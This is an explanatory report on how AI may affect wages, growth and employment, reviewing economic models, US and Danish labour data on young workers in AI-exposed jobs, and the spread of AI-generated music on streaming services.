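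If displaced workers stay idle, the tenth of the workforce that still has jobs earns 28 times as much per person as before. If they move into those jobs instead, the tasks only humans can do are no longer scarcer than other tasks, and each person's pay falls back to its original level even though output has risen tenfold. If firms then build ten times as many machines, human work becomes scarce again and everyone earns 28 times the original wage. But once AI can do the remaining tasks too, pay returns to its original level, however many machines there are.

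Korinek and Suh describe this as a race. Automation squeezes workers into fewer tasks, while the building of more machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. They simulate four versions, each starting with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising.
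- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly, then collapse before AI can do everything.
- **Full automation in 5 years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks.** Wages collapse early, but start growing again around year nine, once firms have built enough machines.

With these parameters, the collapse leaves wages at little more than a third of their starting level. In the two scenarios with full automation, wages stay there while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. The burst of automation would count as a recoverable shock, but its first few years look much like those of the five-year scenario, in which wages never recover.

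Much therefore depends on whether some human work will always be too complex for AI. Korinek and Suh consider both possibilities, and point out that the human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests a limit to how complex human tasks can be. They also doubt that new kinds of jobs would protect human labour permanently. Prompt engineering, for instance, is a new job that consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result. An AI that had already mastered those abilities could do the job as soon as it appeared.

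Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, human labour eventually stops being scarce even under business as usual. In their example, wages peak after about ten years. If AI also automates research, technical progress can raise wages again after a collapse. They do not combine the two extensions, so the model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

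The basic model also assumes that workers can change jobs instantly, although an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician. When Korinek and Suh change the model so that workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more while everyone else's pay collapses.

### Weak links and slow growth

Computers have improved more than almost any other technology, but they have not made growth explode. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, attribute this to "weak links", the scarce tasks that hold back everything else. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3 and ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive while nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and unlimited software would raise GDP by at most 2% if σ is one half or lower. Unlimited cognitive work, which they count as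 a third of the economy, would raise GDP by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

These calculations leave out what people would do with the unlimited software or thinking. They could use it to design better chips and robots, which would ease other bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in simulations of the whole economy. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

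If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raised that figure to 13%. Income in this fast simulation becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so limits that the model omits, such as land and energy, would eventually have to slow growth.

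In both simulations, the long-run outcome depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3% of all tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people themselves improve, and labour's share of income approaches 100%. If AI can do every task, labour's share falls to zero. But in the slower simulation, the growth rates in these two cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so slow growth over the next few decades would be poor evidence that people will keep their economic role.

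The historical evidence behind the model is weaker than its precise results suggest. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of US business productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if automation had stopped that year. To measure how many tasks firms automated, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. They also estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

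Critics also think automation could come much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 for this reason. Experts surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expected only about 4% even if AI progressed rapidly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

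Weak links also explain why AI can raise pay in one occupation and cut it in another. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Jones explains that reading scans is only part of their job, and that wages can rise even when 75% of a job's tasks are automated. A self-driving taxi, by contrast, replaces everything an Uber driver does, so drivers' wages would fall.

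### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known estimate of a small effect is from 2024, by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. In the published version, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He lowers this to less than 0.53% because early studies of AI looked at tasks that are easy to learn. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), Acemoglu put the share of tasks at 4.6%, which implies an average saving of about 14% of each task's cost.

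The method works well for small changes, so most of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar method but finds in an experiment that each year of progress in leading models cuts the time needed for professional tasks by 8%. Extending that trend gives about 20% productivity growth over a decade, roughly thirty times Acemoglu's higher figure. The economists Aghion and Bunel, whom Jones and Tonetti cite, estimate 0.7 percentage points a year, while Acemoglu estimates less than 0.1.

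The 20% figure assumes that the trend will continue, and that gains in an experiment will carry over to ordinary workplaces. The method also becomes less accurate as the changes get larger, because it ignores the growing importance of bottleneck tasks. If AI increased output tenfold on 90% of tasks, the method would predict a 7.9-fold rise in total output, compared with a 5.3-fold rise in the bottleneck calculation.

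Acemoglu has barely changed the estimate since. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Acemoglu expected a gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks. Acemoglu argued that current models cannot read social situations and often fail where human judgment matters most. One of the reasons Acemoglu gave in 2024 was that very few US companies used AI, but about a quarter now do. Adoption alone doesn't show that AI is saving those companies much money, but 5% looks low for a decade in which AI keeps improving.

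Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would need something close to AGI. This weakens the estimate as an objection to Korinek and Suh, who ask what happens if AI does reach that point. Acemoglu would prefer AI that lets people do things they could not do before. Podcasts, for example, greatly increased demand for news. Such AI could keep people in work for a long time, but only while they do some part of the new tasks better or more cheaply than AI.

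### Wages when AI can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that if AI could do all work and computing power kept growing, nobody could in the long run earn more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. If the computing power needed to do an architect's work for a year cost $40,000, clients would have no reason to pay an architect more.

AI would eventually do all the kinds of work that growth depends on, perhaps including energy production, logistics and science, although people could still work alongside it. People might keep some supplementary work to themselves, meaning work that doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. Restrepo suggests this could include crafts, literature and hospitality. Using scarce computing power for these jobs might never be worthwhile, but only because people would do them for less than the AI would cost. Wages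 would therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income would approach zero.

It is very unclear how quickly this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the computers match at most 100,000 brains, so replacing billions of workers would take far more computing power. But a brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much a particular job requires. A calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the operations a brain needs, and AI might do accounting or translation with a similarly small fraction.

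Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything the old way, they could earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy that uses its resources efficiently, their work must be worth at least as much outside the zone, because otherwise moving them into it would raise output.

This guarantee is limited because it assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of these resources, and that total income from wages and land would still rise, though this is less reassuring for people who own no land.

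Restrepo's economy before AI has no computing power, so the proof only guarantees that people will earn at least what they could from their own labour. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's model, where wages collapse to what people would earn without machines. Workers in rich countries earn far more than that today because they work with a great deal of equipment, so losing most of their pay would be consistent with both results.

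The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group, so individuals could still do badly. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, Restrepo expects gradual change, with time for people to move between tasks. If instead nobody has worked out how to automate some tasks, each breakthrough could suddenly cut the pay of everyone who does the task it automates.

### What could keep human work valuable?

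**Physical work** is the most obvious remaining bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If AI could do only office work, this work would become scarce relative to office work, so electricians and carers might earn much more. But displaced office workers would compete for these jobs, at least the ones that don't take years to learn, and hold wages down even without robots.

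Whether this protection lasts depends on robots, because AI cannot do every task without them. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for five years. It costs $2.50 an hour, plus electricity and repairs, and a person doing the same work could not charge much more. Robots should spread more slowly than software, because each one takes materials and factory time. Reliability can also take a long time to achieve. Jones notes that self-driving cars reached an early milestone in 2005, more than twenty years ago. However, Korinek and Suh expect the AI models that threaten office work to improve robots too. Physical work therefore seems more likely to delay full automation than to prevent it.

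**Legal requirements** could reserve some jobs for people permanently. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, wages can keep growing even if AI could do every job. In their 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would start slowing automation in year 14. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. A country that did this alone would also fall far behind its rivals.

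Laws that require humans to do certain jobs can also weaken. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, defendants might demand them. Doctors who must by law approve every prescription could end up just clicking a button, in which case a hospital would need very few of them.

**Trust** helps people keep work for two reasons. A client may trust an experienced lawyer because the lawyer usually wins, but AI can build a record of success too. The client may also want someone who can lose their licence or go to prison for cheating. An AI system cannot face those penalties, though the company behind it could offer insurance and accept legal liability. Accountability might therefore preserve some senior jobs but not the large staffs who work under them.

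**A taste for human-made things** is different, because better AI cannot satisfy it. Chess programs have been stronger than any person for many years, but audiences still watch people play. Jones suggests that people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as art, music and sport. Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. That is convincing for medicine, where parents mainly want the child to get better, but less so for a friend's wedding speech or a football match, where human involvement is much of what people value.

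How much work this taste for human-made things could support depends on how spending changes as people get richer. Suppose a country's income rises from 100 to 1,000. If people always spend a tenth of their income on human-made things, that spending rises from 10 to 100, and labour's share of income can't fall below roughly 10%. If they only want the same concerts and handmade gifts as before, at the same prices, that spending stays at 10 and falls to 1% of income.

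The elasticity of substitution between human-made and machine-made versions of the same thing matters here too. As machine-made goods get cheaper, human-made ones become relatively expensive. A handmade chair has a close substitute, so most buyers will probably switch to the machine-made one. For fans of a football team, a match between robots is hardly a substitute, so they may keep paying even as tickets take up more of their budget. But millions of fans can watch the same match, so strong demand doesn't necessarily create many jobs. Services that one person provides to a few others, such as teaching music or hosting guests, could employ far more people.

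Buyers have less reason to pay extra for human work if sellers can pass off AI work as human. Korinek and Suh imagine a robot priest that performs slightly imperfectly so that nobody realises it is a robot. And if a few owners received most of the income, jobs that rely on buyers preferring humans would depend on what those owners enjoyed.

### A smaller share of a larger income

Workers' pay can rise while their share of income falls. Autor and Kausik cite Bureau of Labor Statistics data showing that the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They estimate that the long decline in the share helped workers, accounting for about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019.

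Workers gained more from higher output than they lost from labour's smaller share. For the United States, Autor and Kausik estimate that a 1% fall in labour's share (for example, from 60% to 59.4%) raises wages by about 2.4%. They also find a positive effect on wages in the eleven other rich countries they studied, though with much less data.

This is good evidence that a falling labour share does not by itself mean workers are getting poorer, but it is much weaker evidence about a share close to zero. In Autor and Kausik's model, wages are highest at some intermediate share and fall to zero as the share does, unless the amount of capital per worker keeps growing. Their estimates also come from decades in which people did most cognitive work. The result assumes competitive markets as well. If the share falls because a few dominant companies charge more and pay less, workers lose. Even when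 average wages rise, pay in some occupations can fall.

Living standards also depend on which prices change. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 40 on housing and energy and 60 on everything else. AI cuts its pay to 70 but makes everything else 80% cheaper, so those purchases cost 12. If housing and energy costs rise by a quarter, to 50, the household can buy all it bought before for 62 and have 8 left. If they double to 80 because data centre operators are bidding for the same land and electricity, the same purchases cost 92, more than the household earns.

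## What do jobs, wages and output show so far?

By late 2026, AI had not visibly reduced total employment in the United States, the country with the most detailed data. The most worrying sign is that firms have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties for the kinds of office work that AI does well. Economists disagree about how much of that cutback AI has caused.

### The US economy in late 2026

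The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected it to gain 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because people were leaving the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year, or about 0.6% (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The participation rate was 61.8% (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026).

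We would see figures like these if AI were making people give up on work, but ageing or a fall in immigration would also produce them. The sectors that cut jobs in November don't suggest that AI was the cause either. Leisure and hospitality, where AI does little of the work, lost 31,000 jobs, while manufacturing gained 13,000, partly because of investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers were reacting to high interest rates and inflation. One economist Rainey quotes considered the jobs report very strong because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one.

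Whether pay is falling depends on the measure. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. But hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

US GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), which is how much it would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had first estimated 3.4%, after 2.2% in the second quarter (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Growth swung between almost nothing and 4% during 2025, so one fast quarter isn't strong evidence of a new trend. Building a data centre also adds to GDP, even if the AI inside never makes anyone more productive.

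Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is therefore a better place to look for AI's effects. It grew at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not rise. We would expect figures like these if employers were rapidly replacing workers, but also in an ordinary good quarter. Over the whole year, productivity grew 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

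The labour share offers more support for the pessimists. It fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This series covers businesses outside farming, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure of about 60% for the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues would expect a falling share, but it was already falling decades before chatbots were widely used.

Research on other large economies has not found mass displacement either. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* cites work by Bick and colleagues that found none in Europe or the United States. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues in Britain, Germany and other countries saw little effect on employment or productivity.

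### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can hide large changes in small groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) look for such changes in monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They follow the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, which is how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, as rated by the AI model GPT-4.

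Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs they started with, the exposed groups had 89 rather than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025, so the gap has widened. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

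The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them. Young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. The change is easy to miss because a graduate who never gets a first job doesn't appear in layoff counts.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use data from the AI company Anthropic on whether people hand a task to its model Claude or work through it with Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly work with the AI, especially for experienced workers. Base pay hardly differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid office work.

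Total employment still grew, by 6% in these firms and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers, and a little over half of them started out in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2% of employment in the sample.

### What else could explain the gap?

The study compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so anything else that hurt young office workers after 2022 could produce the same result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several alternative explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding another characteristic constant. The table gives the difference in employment growth for people aged 22 to 25, in percentage points.

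| Held constant | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

**Interest rates** are an obvious alternative explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But controlling for sensitivity to interest rates makes little difference, because the increases hit industries like construction hardest, and construction has little exposure to AI. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020, though, so it might miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

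**Earlier over-hiring** explains part of the decline but probably not most of it. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020, during the pandemic boom, and have since lost about 30. The end of the boom could explain the loss of the first 13 points, but the other 17 leave young workers in exposed jobs well below where they stood before the pandemic. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the result.

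**Remote work** might hurt beginners if firms find it harder to train them at a distance. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found that AI exposure mattered. Nobody has fully explained the difference.

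**Education** is the most serious problem. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimate by half or more, and of the four estimates in the last two rows, only the −9.1 is statistically significant even by a loose test. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach, in which case holding education constant would hide much of AI's real effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations.

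It is also unclear how well ADP's clients represent the country, since they are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey.

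There is no agreed way to measure AI exposure. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures, some based on what AI could do and others on what people use it for. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they differed most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. These differences are a good reason to distrust rankings of individual occupations, but they don't undermine the payroll result much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative measures and each time found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%.

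### Evidence from government records

Tucker, of the US Census Bureau, found a similar decline without using ADP's data. Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* (2026) uses government records that link workers to employers, and compares industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, but it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

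Hiring in Tucker's data dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out. That timing looks like evidence both for and against AI as the cause, because very few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Either employers held back on hiring in anticipation of AI's effects, or something else around the same time caused the drop. Tucker also finds some signs that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

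Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, checked the pattern in the government's monthly household survey. According to a summary in the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, they found that employment fell with AI exposure only among younger workers, and judged the effect on overall unemployment to be slight. Fewer young people were moving straight from outside the labour force into a job, which fits the payroll evidence on hiring. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites research that found similar effects on young people's hiring in Britain.

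Together, these sources suggest that the decline is not just a quirk of one company's payroll data. It is still unclear how large the decline is nationally and how much of it AI caused.

### What Danish records add

Measures of exposure show which jobs AI could affect, but not which workers and firms use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured this use by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations, including software development, accounting, journalism and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours.

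The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how adopters and non-adopters changed after chatbots arrived. If adopters' pay rose by 8% and non-adopters' by 5%, the estimated effect would be three percentage points. If both rose by 5%, it would be zero. The estimates for pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day and reported large benefits.

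Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations, much as it had in the United States. But firms that encouraged their staff to use chatbots had not cut young workers any more than other firms had. If AI were directly replacing young workers, the decline should be steepest where people use it most. This is probably the best evidence that something other than AI explains at least part of the decline in the United States.

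It isn't conclusive, though. A comparison between firms misses anything that affects all of them. For example, a firm without chatbots might stop hiring trainees because it expects to need fewer soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that has chatbots. Growing firms may also adopt AI sooner, which could hide job losses it causes. And the records end in December 2024, when most workplaces had chatbots that answered questions, so they don't cover the effects since then of AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

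### From a faster task to a richer economy

The Danish survey helps explain how AI can save people a lot of time without changing pay or employment. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. But 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other work tasks, some of them new, such as checking what the AI had written. The employer might get more or better work, but hours stay the same, and the gain is limited to the value of what people do with the saved time.

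Software offers some of the largest savings on individual tasks. Suppose a company wants to rewrite an old program. Eight engineers would need a year, at a cost of $1.6 million. With AI agents, one engineer would do it in three months for $50,000, plus $100,000 for computing, so the cost would fall by 91%.

The company saves $1.45 million only if it would otherwise have paid for the rewrite. Many such projects never happen because they cost too much. If the new program cuts server bills by $300,000 over its lifetime, the company gains $150,000 after paying for the work. No engineer loses a job, because the company would not have hired eight of them to do it.

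The effect on the whole economy is smaller still. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so cutting the cost of producing all of it by a quarter over five years would directly save 0.5% of GDP, or 0.1% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of productivity growth over the year to the third quarter. The Bureau later raised that estimate from 2.1% to 2.4%, a revision three times the size of the annual saving from software.

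Better software could make other industries more productive, but this usually takes time. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the present to the early computer age, when firms spent years on training and reorganisation before productivity rose. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity can stagnate or dip before it climbs. The comparison is plausible, and it means that small effects today don't rule out large ones later. But a technology that never raised productivity could also show small effects early on, so the comparison needs a productivity surge at some point to support it.

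### The economists' warning

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement, "We Must Act Now". Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The statement warns that AI could become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and calls for work on policies and institutions to steer AI towards complementing people.

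The statement contains no new data, and its main claims are about what AI "may" or "could" do. Its organisers include Brynjolfsson, whose own study found no widespread displacement. The two are compatible because the study covers the period up to June 2026 and the statement is about the next decade. Another organiser, Anton Korinek, argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) notes that Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, and the chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the statement. People at AI companies have some interest in others believing that AI will be very powerful.

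But that can't explain why Acemoglu signed, because he expects AI to add little to productivity. In China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026), he says that if AI did to other work what robots did to manufacturing, but faster, the harm to people's livelihoods would be severe. A technology can displace many workers while barely raising output if it does their jobs only slightly more cheaply than they did.

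In June, The Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Karger and colleagues concluded in March that AI's effect on the whole economy was hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. They cite research showing that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable and that, in the sectors most exposed to AI, employment had lagged but wages had not fallen.

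These economists and the signatories mostly agree about the present, but they disagree about how much evidence the past few years provide about much more capable AI.

### What would an early disruption look like?

In an ordinary technology shift, some occupations shrink and others employ the people who would have worked in the shrinking ones. In the early stage of a severe disruption, job losses would spread faster than other occupations could grow.

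| | Ordinary shift | Early severe disruption | Latest US evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses work | Mainly beginners in a few occupations | Experienced workers in many occupations | A clear gap only for the youngest workers |
| How they lose it | Firms hire less | Layoffs rise and few firms are hiring | Hiring and departures have both fallen |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Holds up or rises | Falls as displaced workers compete | Little difference in base pay |
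| Where people go | Into other occupations | Out of the labour force | Other jobs have offset most of the loss among young workers, but the labour force is shrinking |
| Productivity | Rises gradually | Rises quickly for years while hours fall | Up 2.4% over the year, with one very fast quarter |

Most of the evidence fits an ordinary shift, but some signs of a more serious disruption would appear late. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation over 20 years, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so steady pay is only mildly reassuring. Layoffs may also come late, because employers find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone. In California, Hyman and colleagues (cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues) have already found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

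Employment totals are also too noisy to give much warning. The official estimate of jobs added in September 2026 fell from 60,000 to 3,000 after revision. AI could be eliminating 20,000 jobs a month, or 240,000 a year, and no one could detect it in those totals.

The present data therefore can't distinguish an ordinary shift from the start of something much worse, though they do show that no severe disruption had happened by late 2026. More detailed figures could give an earlier warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the Canaries Dashboard, which tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month. If the gap spread to workers in their thirties and forties, education and pandemic schooling would become much less convincing explanations. Following the people who were 22 in 2024 would also show whether those who missed out on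 a first office job had caught up by 2030.

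## How much human-made culture is AI already displacing?

Payroll records are a poor guide to AI's effect on culture, because many songwriters, illustrators and translators work freelance, and far more people write or play music without pay. Other evidence suggests that AI already makes a very large share of new songs and web articles, but that these get a much smaller share of people's attention. Some freelancers have lost income, but we mostly don't know how many people have stopped making things.

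Displacement can mean that people produce a smaller share of new work, that their work gets a smaller share of audience attention or income, or that fewer people still make things themselves. These measures can move in different directions. Suppose 100 musicians release one song each, and one person uses AI to release 900. AI has made 90% of the new songs. But if nobody plays the AI songs, they get no share of attention or income, and 100 of the 101 people releasing music still make it themselves.

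*Memetic Capture* proposes weighting works by the attention they receive. That makes sense for judging who influences culture, but it wouldn't register the disappearance of a hobby that never had an audience.

### Music: half the uploads, few of the plays

Music has unusually good data because streaming services track both uploads and plays. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks got only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

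The fraud works because streaming services generally divide their revenue according to plays. A fraudster can upload thousands of songs and have bots play each one a few times, which is harder to spot than millions of plays of one song. Making the songs with AI costs almost nothing. If 85% of the plays are fake, genuine listening to AI tracks is only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. According to AppleInsider, an Apple Music executive gave a similar figure in April, saying that more than a third of the tracks the service received were entirely AI-made but got less than 0.5% of listening.

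Comparing AI's share of new uploads with its share of all streams makes AI music look less popular than it is, because nearly all AI tracks are recent and much of what people play is old. According to the *Midyear Report* (2026) from Luminate, an entertainment data company, only 34% of US world music streams go to tracks from the past 18 months, and that is the highest share of any genre. AI's share of listening to new music is therefore probably at least three times its share of all listening. Even so, AI tracks would get only around 1% of genuine plays of new music, despite making up about half of new tracks.

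*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The share among new joiners was 43% in June, according to Deezer (2026), so it seems to be rising quickly. However, a single track is enough for someone to be counted. If only about one song in 600 were AI-made, and those songs were scattered at random through libraries of 500 songs, 57% of the libraries would contain at least one.

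The biggest AI acts are small by industry standards. The most popular one in Luminate (2026) had about 117 million US streams by late February, while Americans streamed 732.7 billion songs in the first half of the year. Luminate still says that AI music is no longer a novelty at the margins, which is reasonable if it is comparing these acts with an ordinary new band.

### What the platforms' rules do to the numbers

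People may play little AI music because they don't like it, or because they rarely come across it. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives the second explanation. The company keeps every AI track it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its 1% to 3% figure mostly reflects what people play without Deezer promoting it.

Spotify kept more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of its recommendations in roughly the first ten months of 2026, and it now labels some artist profiles "AI Persona" and doesn't recommend them, according to Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*. Tidal, a smaller rival, pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks, and the music shop Bandcamp banned them in January.

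AI music can find listeners when a platform promotes it. Sienna Rose, a suspected AI artist, released ten albums in four months and had three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 chart before questions arose, according to Consequence's *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge*. But a few hits among tens of millions of tracks don't show how the average AI song would do if services recommended it freely. Apple's low figure suggests demand is weak even without Deezer's rules, but Apple can also detect AI tracks and may be limiting their reach.

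Spotify and Deezer also label different things. Spotify's badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made (Spotify, 2026). Someone who releases an AI-generated album under their own name and face might therefore avoid the badge, while Deezer would tag the same album. This makes the number of AI personas on Spotify a poor measure of how many AI songs it carries.

### Can the detectors be trusted?

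Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than ten of the roughly 90,000 human tracks that arrive each day, far too few to affect the totals.

These error rates presumably apply to the song generators Deezer knows about. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's researchers have acknowledged that the tool can detect songs only from certain generators and that uploaders can get around it. Deezer's count also leaves out songs that are only partly AI-made. Both gaps make AI's share look too small. But Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it gains if people think AI music is a serious problem and the detector works well.

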